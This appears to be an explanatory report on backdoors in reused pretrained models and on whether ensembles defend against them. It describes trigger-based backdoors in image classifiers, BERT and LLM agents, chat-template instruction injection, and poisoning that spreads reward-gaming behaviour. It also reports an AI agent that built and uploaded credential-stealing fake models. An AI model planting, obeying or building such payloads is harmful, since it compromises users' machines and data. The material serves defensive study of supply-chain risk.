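# Backdoors in reused pretrained models, and whether combining several models protects against them

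## Reused models, backdoors and ensembles

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that someone has trained on a large dataset and that other people download and adapt to their own task. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for that task. People share many of these models through model repositories, public sites where anyone can upload and download models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public models on Hugging Face, the largest repository, on 28 February 2026.

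A downloaded model can carry a backdoor (some authors write "trojan"), which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a signal the attacker chose. One proposed protection is to combine several models from different suppliers into an ensemble, a system that produces one output from all of them, in the hope that the clean models will outweigh a backdoored one. A model in the ensemble that carries a backdoor is called a compromised member. Developers can combine the models' answers, their internal features or their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and an attack works differently in each case.

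### Why developers reuse models

Reusing a pretrained model avoids the expense of training a large network from scratch. When *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this practice, training an image model often took weeks of computation on many processors, while fine-tuning an existing one could take a few hours on a single graphics card. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons for reuse in current software, where developers save the cost of training and get a working product sooner. Developers can now load a model with one function call.

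Developers also tend to keep the models they adopt, so a bad choice can remain in a product for a long time. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that use pretrained models. The set of models changed in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release comparisons, about a third as often as the ordinary software libraries did, and projects mostly added new models while keeping the old ones.

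*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry between April and July 2023. Of these, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and 24.3% used no third-party models at all. These figures are a rough guide, because the researchers recruited through social media, online AI communities and their own contacts, and the data are now three years old.

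### From upload to deployment

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced how other people's software used one sentiment classifier (a model that sorts text by the feeling it expresses) from Hugging Face. The model had been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Code in 449 software projects referred to it, developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, and 82 public web apps used it. A scanner had flagged the model because its file can run code when loaded. This is not evidence of a backdoor in the weights, but a backdoor could have spread by the same routes.

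The attacker may be the person who made and uploaded the model. According to *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), when a user adopts a third-party model, the attacker controls the training data, the training procedure and the model itself, and the user controls how the model runs afterwards. A user who has the model's files, rather than just the ability to query it over the internet, can also modify it. An attacker without a reputation can give the model a name similar to a popular model's.

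The original makers of language models typically release them at full numerical precision, and volunteers then produce the compressed versions that most people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the dominant format for compressed models (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). Anyone who redistributes a model this way can alter the file before passing it on, and users tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

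An attacker who has broken into the hosting server, or who intercepts an unencrypted connection, can swap the model file during the download. Few developers seem to check. Nguyen and colleagues searched for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that use flagged models, and none of the patterns they found included code that verifies where the model came from.

Backdoors can survive fine-tuning, even though it changes the model's weights and is usually outside the attacker's control. Many developers then upload their fine-tuned models for others to reuse, so a surviving backdoor can be passed on again. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the descendants of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 over five generations.

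After deployment, the attacker only needs the model to receive an input that contains the trigger. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 39.5% of respondents said that outsiders could query their model. Attackers without direct access can sometimes still trigger the backdoor, for example by sticking something on a road sign and waiting for a car running the model to pass, or by choosing a trigger phrase that ordinary users will type on their own.

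### A sign classifier with a backdoor

The standard example is the road sign attack by Gu and colleagues. They trained a network on 8,612 images of US traffic to find signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Their triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. In one version of the attack, they trained the network to misclassify any sign with the sticker. A network without the backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of signs with a yellow square, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored network.

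In the other version, the attacker wanted the network to make a particular mistake, reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The output the attacker wants when the trigger is present is called the target class, which here is "speed limit". The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

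Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the system gives the attacker's chosen output. In symbols, let $C(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$, $y$ the correct answer, $G(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ the target class:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[C(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[C(G(x)) = t].$$

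For the stop-sign attack, Gu and colleagues measured these values:

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Attack success rate (stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not reported |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor, bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor, flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A developer who tests the yellow-square network on photographs held back for testing gets 89.3% accuracy and has no reason to suspect a backdoor. Those photographs contain no stickers, so the test never triggers the hidden behaviour. The researchers could compare 89.3% with 90.0% only because they had also trained a network without the backdoor, which someone who downloads a single model does not have. The bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, however, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a tester with a good baseline might well have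 become suspicious.

Testing with stickers would not help much either, unless the tester guessed the right one, because the attacker chooses the trigger. It can also be tiny. In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

### The model supply chain

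Gu and colleagues also examined how people obtained pretrained models, a process they called the model supply chain, by analogy with physical goods. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack, meaning an attack that plants a backdoor through doctored training examples.

In 2017 the most popular source of pretrained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 models for the Caffe software. An entry typically gave a download address and a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file changes. For one model, Network in Network, the published hash did not match the file that users received. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. They also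 found 22 entries with no hash.

The audit found no attack, but it suggested that an attacker who replaced a file would probably have gone undetected. A matching hash would have confirmed only that the file was the one the publisher posted, and an attacker who publishes a backdoored model can publish a correct hash with it.

### What an attacker can plant

People use "malicious model" to mean several different things. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2026), joint guidance from eight countries' cyber security agencies, published in March by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists malicious code in the model package separately from a backdoor in the model. The term can also refer to a model with instructions hidden in an accompanying file.

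Malicious program code in a model file is ordinary malware. Some formats, above all Python's pickle, can execute code while the file loads, which lets an attacker gain access to the machine regardless of what the model later outputs. Repositories scan for such code, and in a survey reported in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading shared models from a site with scanners. Combining models does not protect against this attack, because the code runs before the models' outputs are combined, and each additional model is another file that might contain it.

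An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing a model's weights by adding instructions to the files that accompany it. A language model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that converts a conversation into the text format used in the model's training. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the altered template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, before anything the operator wrote. Otherwise, it produces the normal prompt. Across eighteen models, the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on other prompts. The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. However, a template is readable text, and a developer can remove the attack by restoring the maker's original version.

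A backdoor in the weights is harder to deal with because it consists of numbers among millions or billions of others, not text that someone could read. The file may contain no program code and come with a harmless template. More rarely, attackers build a backdoor into the network's architecture, the layout of its computations. Backdoors in the weights are the kind that ensembles might plausibly counter, since the damage shows up in the model's output.

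### Four ways to combine models

The word "ensemble" covers arrangements that have little in common under attack:

- In hard voting, each model names one answer and the answer with the most votes wins. A compromised member has a single vote, however confident it is.
- In soft voting, the system averages the models' scores or probabilities and picks the answer with the highest average. Confidence counts here, so a compromised member that is nearly certain can outweigh honest members that are in doubt.
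- Feature fusion joins the internal features of several models, meaning the numbers they compute on the way to an answer, and passes them to one trained output layer. The members cast no separate votes, and the training of that layer settles how much influence each of them has.
- Weight averaging takes several models with the same architecture and averages their parameters into one model, which makes it the simplest form of model merging. Afterwards only one model runs, with the compromised member's weights mixed into it.

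The joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and its partners also recommends "ensemble methods", but for detection. Developers train several models on the same problem, compare their outputs, and investigate any model whose outputs differ from the others. However, a well-made backdoored model differs only on inputs that contain the trigger, and the developer may not have any such inputs.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, makes the case for voting. Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a clean model, often fool other clean models too, but a backdoor trigger works only on a model that someone has tampered with. A developer could therefore take models from different sources and accept only the majority's answer. Even if two suppliers both delivered backdoored models, the review considers it doubtful that they would have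 chosen the same trigger. It also considers voting more practical than building everything in-house.

The simplest argument for ensembles assumes that only one member is compromised and that the others do not respond to its trigger. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Two models from different accounts may descend from the same base model, as the Granite family illustrates, so using different sources may offer less protection than it seems to. The sign experiment gives a small reason to question the second assumption. Networks without the backdoor still dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% accuracy when the yellow square was on the sign. Some of those extra mistakes could match the attacker's answer by chance, and in a vote among three models, one such mistake plus the compromised model's vote would make a majority.

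## How a backdoor is planted and survives fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a downloaded model, they change its weights using data that the attacker has probably never seen. This sometimes erases a backdoor, but in other cases the backdoor works almost as well as before. Whether it survives depends largely on what the attacker trained the network to do and which weights the developers' training changes.

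### The attacker's two aims

The attacker wants high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. In Gu and colleagues' setup, the user sets a minimum accuracy for accepting the model, and the attacker must reach it without seeing the user's test data.

Both aims fit into one formula. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $F_\theta(x)$ for its output on input $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss. As before, $y$ is the correct answer, $G(x)$ is the input with the trigger added, and $t$ is the target class. The attacker looks for weights that minimise

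$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_\theta(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_\theta(G(x)),\,t)\big].$$

The first term is the average loss on clean data, and the second is the average loss on triggered data. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Setting $\lambda$ too low makes the backdoor weak, and setting it too high can reduce accuracy on clean data.

Ordinary training minimises this same sum if someone has slipped triggered examples with false labels into the training data. When one example in ten carries the trigger, $\lambda$ is 1/9. One in ten was enough for Gu and colleagues' attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, and raising that share made the backdoor more reliable but increased the errors on clean digits.

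A single network can satisfy both terms because it has room for a trigger detector alongside its normal functions. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the late image-processing layers of their traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. To remove the backdoor, later training would have to erase this detector or disconnect it from the output.

### Poisoning the data or editing the weights

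An attacker can plant a backdoor without handling the model, by poisoning data that someone else then trains on. Alternatively, the attacker can change a finished model's weights and publish the result, which requires no access to the original training data. Changing the weights often involves training too, since the attacker may minimise the two-part objective on a small dataset of their own.

In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) compared these routes on image models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded 99.62% of the time when they poisoned the user's fine-tuning data and 96.48% when they edited the released model. The success rate from editing varied more across tasks and models, from 66.34% to 99.18%, because the attacker did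 not know what the model would later be used for.

Poisoning the pretraining data was the hardest attack, because the pictures have no labels to falsify. The attacker could only add the trigger to pictures of the target class and hope that the model would associate the two. One trigger per picture barely worked, probably because pretraining hides up to three quarters of each picture, often including the trigger. With nine copies of the trigger in each picture, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.89%.

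*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, considers weight editing better suited to supply-chain attacks, on the grounds that fine-tuning easily overwrites a backdoor planted by simple data poisoning. That reason is too simple as a general rule, because some data-poisoned backdoors in recent language models have survived fine-tuning very well. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on the observation that fine-tuning mainly changes a language model's top layers, those nearest the output, so a backdoor deeper in the network lasts longer.

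### Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the poison, although the two-part objective suggests it should dilute it. In the simplest case, they fine-tuned a small network that classified handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images, which showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When the researchers put the patch on new images of these digits, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s.

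Adding 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch and with correct labels, raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the increase. In the poisoned images, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so either could have explained the label 7. The clean images of 0 to 4 ruled out the digit, leaving the patch as the explanation. The trigger almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4 even without these extra images, but adding them spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

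The effect was larger in a language model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on one model's output can pass its behavior to another, even through seemingly unrelated text, if both started from the same weights. A copy trained only on the lists for Michael never answered in German. A copy trained on those lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users answered 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others. Without the lists for other users, training for longer had no effect, and using twenty times as many lists for Michael produced at most 4.0% German answers.

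Clarke and colleagues also tried planting harmful behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a grading test under a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed near 4.5%.

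They explain the effect with a small regression model. If there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the unwanted trait that appears on triggered prompts is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constant $a$ describes how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and $c$ describes how hard it is to link the trait to the trigger. The researchers assume $a$ is much smaller than $c$, since the task takes up most of each example and the trigger is only a name. With their illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives $L \approx 0.76$. They did not fit these constants to the data, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the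 model. The model also does not explain why another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

When someone fine-tunes on data from several suppliers, testing one supplier's data in isolation may reveal nothing. However, the clean and poisoned examples in these experiments were part of the same training run, so the results do not imply that clean fine-tuning usually strengthens a backdoor already in a downloaded model.

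### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested that later stage in 2017. They imagined a user who downloads their backdoored network for US traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. Because the Swedish signs fall into five classes instead of three, the user keeps the convolutional layers, which turn pixels into features, and retrains the three layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish images.

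| Network for Swedish signs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

A user comparing the two networks on clean images would have preferred the backdoored one. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the network without a backdoor. The neurons that detected the trigger on US signs also responded to it on Swedish signs.

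The attack is fairly weak, since the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. The new layers had never trained on a triggered image, so the detector's signal probably disturbed their outputs without favoring any one class. Gu and colleagues strengthened the attack by multiplying the weights that feed the detector neurons before releasing the US network. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1% and clean accuracy to 68.3%. A factor of 100 reduced them to 30.8% and 59.4%, at which point a user might well reject the model.

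The test was also a favourable one for the attacker, because the user left the layers containing the detector unchanged.

### Making one input look like another

In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker can choose which wrong answer the system gives, and the backdoor still works after the developer has retrained every layer. The paper divides a system into two parts. The reused part, a feature extractor $f$, turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers that describes the input. The developer adds a classifier $g$, which turns this vector into an answer, $g(f(x))$. The attacker knows nothing about $g$, the developer's data or the fine-tuning method.

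The attacker picks one input, such as a photograph of themselves, and a reference input from the class they want the model to predict, such as a photograph of the person they hope to impersonate. They then adjust a small share of the weights in $f$ to move the first input's feature vector towards the second's, while changing the feature vectors of other inputs as little as possible. The trigger is that particular input or a slightly noisy or blurred version of it, so the attacker cannot add it to other inputs as they could a sticker.

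If the two vectors became identical, any classifier would give both photographs the same answer, so the attacker would not need to know which one the developer had built. In practice the vectors match only partially. Ji and colleagues suggest that a partial match is usually enough for the attack to work because developers add simple classifiers, often a single layer, so a shift in the features causes a roughly proportional shift in the output.

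The attack was tested on three systems, and the feature extractor was fine-tuned along with the classifier each time. The success rate here is the share of trials in which the system assigned the chosen input to the attacker's class.

| System | Original training | New task | Attack success rate | Difference in accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | Everyday photographs | Three types of skin lesion | 98% | 0.3 points |
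| Speech recognition | Spoken digits | Spoken digits from another dataset | 96% | 0.6 points |
| Face verification | Faces of 2,622 people | Faces of 500 people | 97% | 0.3 points |

Developers could easily put such small differences in accuracy down to chance. Longer fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. In the skin cancer system, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 96% after 400 passes through the data. The success rate was 99%, 94% and 80% with three other classifier designs. The researchers also used the method against a steering system that joins the features of three models.

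In the speech system, the attack worked best when it altered weights in a middle layer. Small changes near the output were enough to move the feature vector, but fine-tuning soon undid them. Changes near the input had to be large, and they damaged the model's accuracy.

### One trigger for many tasks

A trigger that works on any input is more useful to an attacker than a single prepared photograph. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates such a trigger in BERT, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as spam filtering. BERT turns each text into an output vector, which the developer's classifier takes as input. The researchers trained BERT to produce the same fixed vector for every text that contains the trigger word.

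On clean text, the training loss penalised any difference between the model's outputs and those of an unaltered copy of BERT. On triggered text, it penalised any distance between the model's output vector and the fixed vector. This is the two-part objective with vectors in place of labels. Because the attack needs no labels, one backdoored model can pass the backdoor on to any task whose classifier takes that output vector as input.

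The drawback for the attacker is that the fixed vector could end up in any of the developer's classes, and the only way to find out which is to try the trigger on the finished system. To reach more classes, the researchers planted several triggers, each with its own vector, and spread the vectors out. With eight triggers, they could reach an average of 95% of the classes in a four-class news task and 67.8% in a nine-class YouTube task.

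The success rate of this kind of backdoor can't be measured before fine-tuning, because the model has no classes yet. After fine-tuning, one trigger at the start of the text succeeded 78.3% of the time on average, ranging from 59.8% to 98.7% across six triggers. Three versions of NeuBA, an earlier attack that also used fixed vectors, averaged between 30.6% and 36.1%. Long texts were harder to attack. One trigger word was enough for film-review sentences averaging 23 words, but emails averaging 327 words needed about five.

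In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024; conference version 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues identified two weaknesses in fixed vectors. An arbitrary vector may not correspond to any class that interests the attacker, and fine-tuning tends to erase its link to a trigger that never occurs in the developer's data. TransTroj, their attack on image models, instead uses the average embedding (the model's output vector) of about ten pictures of the target class, which an attacker can find online.

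The attacker first designs the trigger, a faint change across the whole picture, so that even the clean model gives triggered pictures embeddings similar to those of the target class. The attacker then trains the model until the two sets of embeddings are practically indistinguishable, while a second loss term keeps the embeddings of clean pictures where they were. If the target class is "dog", the developer's own dog pictures help preserve the backdoor. Training on them makes the new classifier label that region of the embedding space "dog", and triggered pictures are in the same region.

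During fine-tuning of one image model, TransTroj's success rate in its weakest case fell only from 99.71% after the first pass through the developer's data to 98.68% after the twentieth. On a similar task, NeuBA's fell from 97.33% after the second pass to 46.32% after the twelfth. TransTroj usually changed accuracy on clean inputs by less than one percentage point. It works only if the developer's task includes the target class.

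### Language models and agents

The image attacks show that a backdoor can survive, but they do not say what each step of clean training does to it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximate answer. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered examples, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. A gradient is the direction in the space of weights in which a loss rises fastest. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of $L_b$, $g_c$ the gradient of the developer's clean loss, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. After one clean step from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$,

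$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c.$$

If the product $g_b \cdot g_c$ is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the developer's own training strengthens the backdoor, and if it is near zero, the backdoor barely changes. The starting value $L_b(\theta)$ also matters, because a stronger backdoor takes longer to remove. The approximation holds for one small step, but the gradients can change over thousands of steps.

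Zhan and colleagues tested this on agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks, in this case fixing software. A certain comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of completed tasks and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. They also built a version of the backdoor that they had trained further, before release, to make it stronger and better aligned with clean training. The table gives attack success rates by model size, in billions of parameters:

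| Model | Ordinary backdoor, as released | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor built to last, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then left the remainder almost unchanged. Even a success rate of 7% could be dangerous in an agent that reads many files, because the attacker gets many chances. But planting the backdoor reduced the number of test problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who knew how well the original performed would have noticed the drop. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes choosing the words of the trigger as another way to align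 a backdoor with clean training.

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), data-poisoned backdoors in agents survived far better. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, their success rate was still above 90% on one benchmark and 100% on another. Zhan and colleagues' two factors may explain the contrast. The attackers had poisoned half of the training examples for the first benchmark and a quarter for the second, which probably made the backdoors very strong. For the first benchmark, only 70 of the up to 5,000 clean examples came from the airline customer-service task itself.

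Good results on the developer's own task are weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt. After researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model.

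A backdoor planted during pretraining can also survive in the finished agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through clean fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor survived in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when the poisoned texts declared the unwanted behaviour, but was much weaker when they only demonstrated it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean ones.

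### When fine-tuning weakens a backdoor

Developers can fine-tune in ways that weaken a backdoor more, though these usually have drawbacks. Zhan and colleagues found that training for longer on the same clean data weakened the backdoor further in their 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues tried resetting the last layers of a TransTroj model to random values before fine-tuning. The backdoor held until they reset four layers. Its success rate then fell from 99.73% to 32.92%, but the model's accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 88.33% to 79.49%.

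Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend more on the choice of data than on the amount. In *All-in-One* (2026), researchers planted a dormant attack in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and then fine-tuned the model as an unsuspecting user might. On a dataset of programming instructions, the attack succeeded 14% of the time after 200 steps and had disappeared by step 400. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text activated the attack, which succeeded 93% of the time after 100 steps and still had a high success rate after 1,500. The researchers do not yet know which kinds of data have this effect.

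Fine-tuning can also leave a trigger working but change what it does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents based on Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned them on a second one, as a defender might do to try to overwrite the first. Over 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in whole or in part, and in some agents the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. One agent's middle layers still contained traces of the original trigger even after further training had restored its normal behaviour, much as Gu and colleagues' detector neurons kept responding to stickers on Swedish signs.

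## Malicious model files on public repositories and how they are stopped

So far, this report has described backdoors that researchers planted in models they controlled. The malicious uploads discovered on public repositories in 2026 were simpler. Attackers added program code to a model's package or rewrote its chat template, and some packages contained no model.

### What attackers uploaded in 2026

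The widest search, on 26 November 2026, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the following day. "Victims" is too strong a word, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and loading these files does nothing by itself, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face has since disabled all five. A later check found 2,807 downloads in total and a copy of one model still available from another distributor, Ollama (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

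All five were GGUF files, and they came from two accounts. One account had attached a remote-access program for Windows to the end of two model files, after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The program did nothing until the attacker changed the chat templates a few days later, so that the model's replies included a request to run a command that would start it. The other account published three identical models with a trigger in the template. When a user's message contained a particular everyday phrase, the template added an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of attack in the laboratory.

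Düzgün's software scans files without running them, looking for suspicious templates and for data hidden in GGUF files. The scan covered 572,184 templates. It could not have found a backdoor in the weights, because a model with backdoored weights can have a normal template and no extra data. It also missed anything that Hugging Face had already removed, so the count of five is not an estimate of how many malicious models attackers upload.

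Searches for malicious code give a much higher rate. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and recorded what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, about one in 2,600, compared with one in 650,000 in Düzgün's scan. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar search that confirmed 23 malicious models among 77,974.

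Some models in such counts are probably harmless tests. When Ali and Case tried their software on an earlier collection of 84 malicious models, 16 only printed text, and a few others just created files with names like "YOUAREHACKED.txt".

Other uploads were plainly criminal. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that began in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 repositories, most of them disguised as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The attack relied on the `trust_remote_code` setting, which lets Python files supplied with a model run on the user's machine. If the setting was on, loading the model installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

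The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. Hugging Face's automated scans did not catch it. After Hugging Face and the Chinese repository ModelScope removed the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

In November the security company JFrog reported fake models that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that loaded them. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built and uploaded them. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later the same account released a second fake, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled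 all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no victims.

In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. The copy included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy.

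The table groups these incidents by whether the payload was program code, instructions in an accompanying file, or a backdoor in the weights.

| Incident in 2026 | Kind of payload | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | Program code | The user ran a script that came with the model |
| Fake Qwen2 models, from September | Program code | The user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on |
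| Fake models built by an AI agent, November | Program code | The user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on, or through other unsafe settings |
| Two GGUF models with a hidden program, November | Program code and an altered template | The user ran a command that the model printed |
| Three GGUF models aimed at coding agents, November | Instructions in the template | A common phrase reached an agent that could run commands |

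Turning off `trust_remote_code` would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models, but for part of 2025 and 2026 this was not always enough. Pluto Security found a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, that let a line in a model's configuration file run code even with the setting off. The flaw affected six months of releases on machines with a particular add-on installed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the flaw was fixed on 4 March 2026, three months before the public learned of it.

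Diffusers, a related library, had three flaws of its own. It checked a model for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker could get code past the check and have the loader run it. One version of the attack involved changing a file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May (Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). Neither article reports an attack that used these flaws.

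### Whether attackers have uploaded backdoored weights

None of the reports on these incidents describes a backdoor in the weights. The word "backdoor" can mislead here because security companies often use it for a program that gives an attacker remote access to a computer, as Antipov does for the fake Qwen2 models. In the database of 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, it means a hidden change to the network's architecture.

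PoisonGPT, a well-known case of altered weights on Hugging Face, was a demonstration by the company Mithril Security. In 2023 the company edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first moon landing while otherwise behaving normally. It uploaded the model under a name that closely resembled the original maker's, then publicised what it had done to draw attention to the risk.

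The 2026 searches cannot show that attackers have avoided this method. Düzgün looked at templates and hidden data, and Ali and Case looked at how a model affects the computer running it. A backdoored image classifier does nothing unusual to the computer, so finding the backdoor requires other methods, such as examining the weights.

Attackers have reasons to prefer malicious code to backdoored weights. A cryptocurrency miner starts earning money as soon as someone loads the file, on any machine and whatever the model is for. A backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if someone deploys the model in a system worth attacking and the trigger then reaches the model.

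### How loading a pickle file runs code

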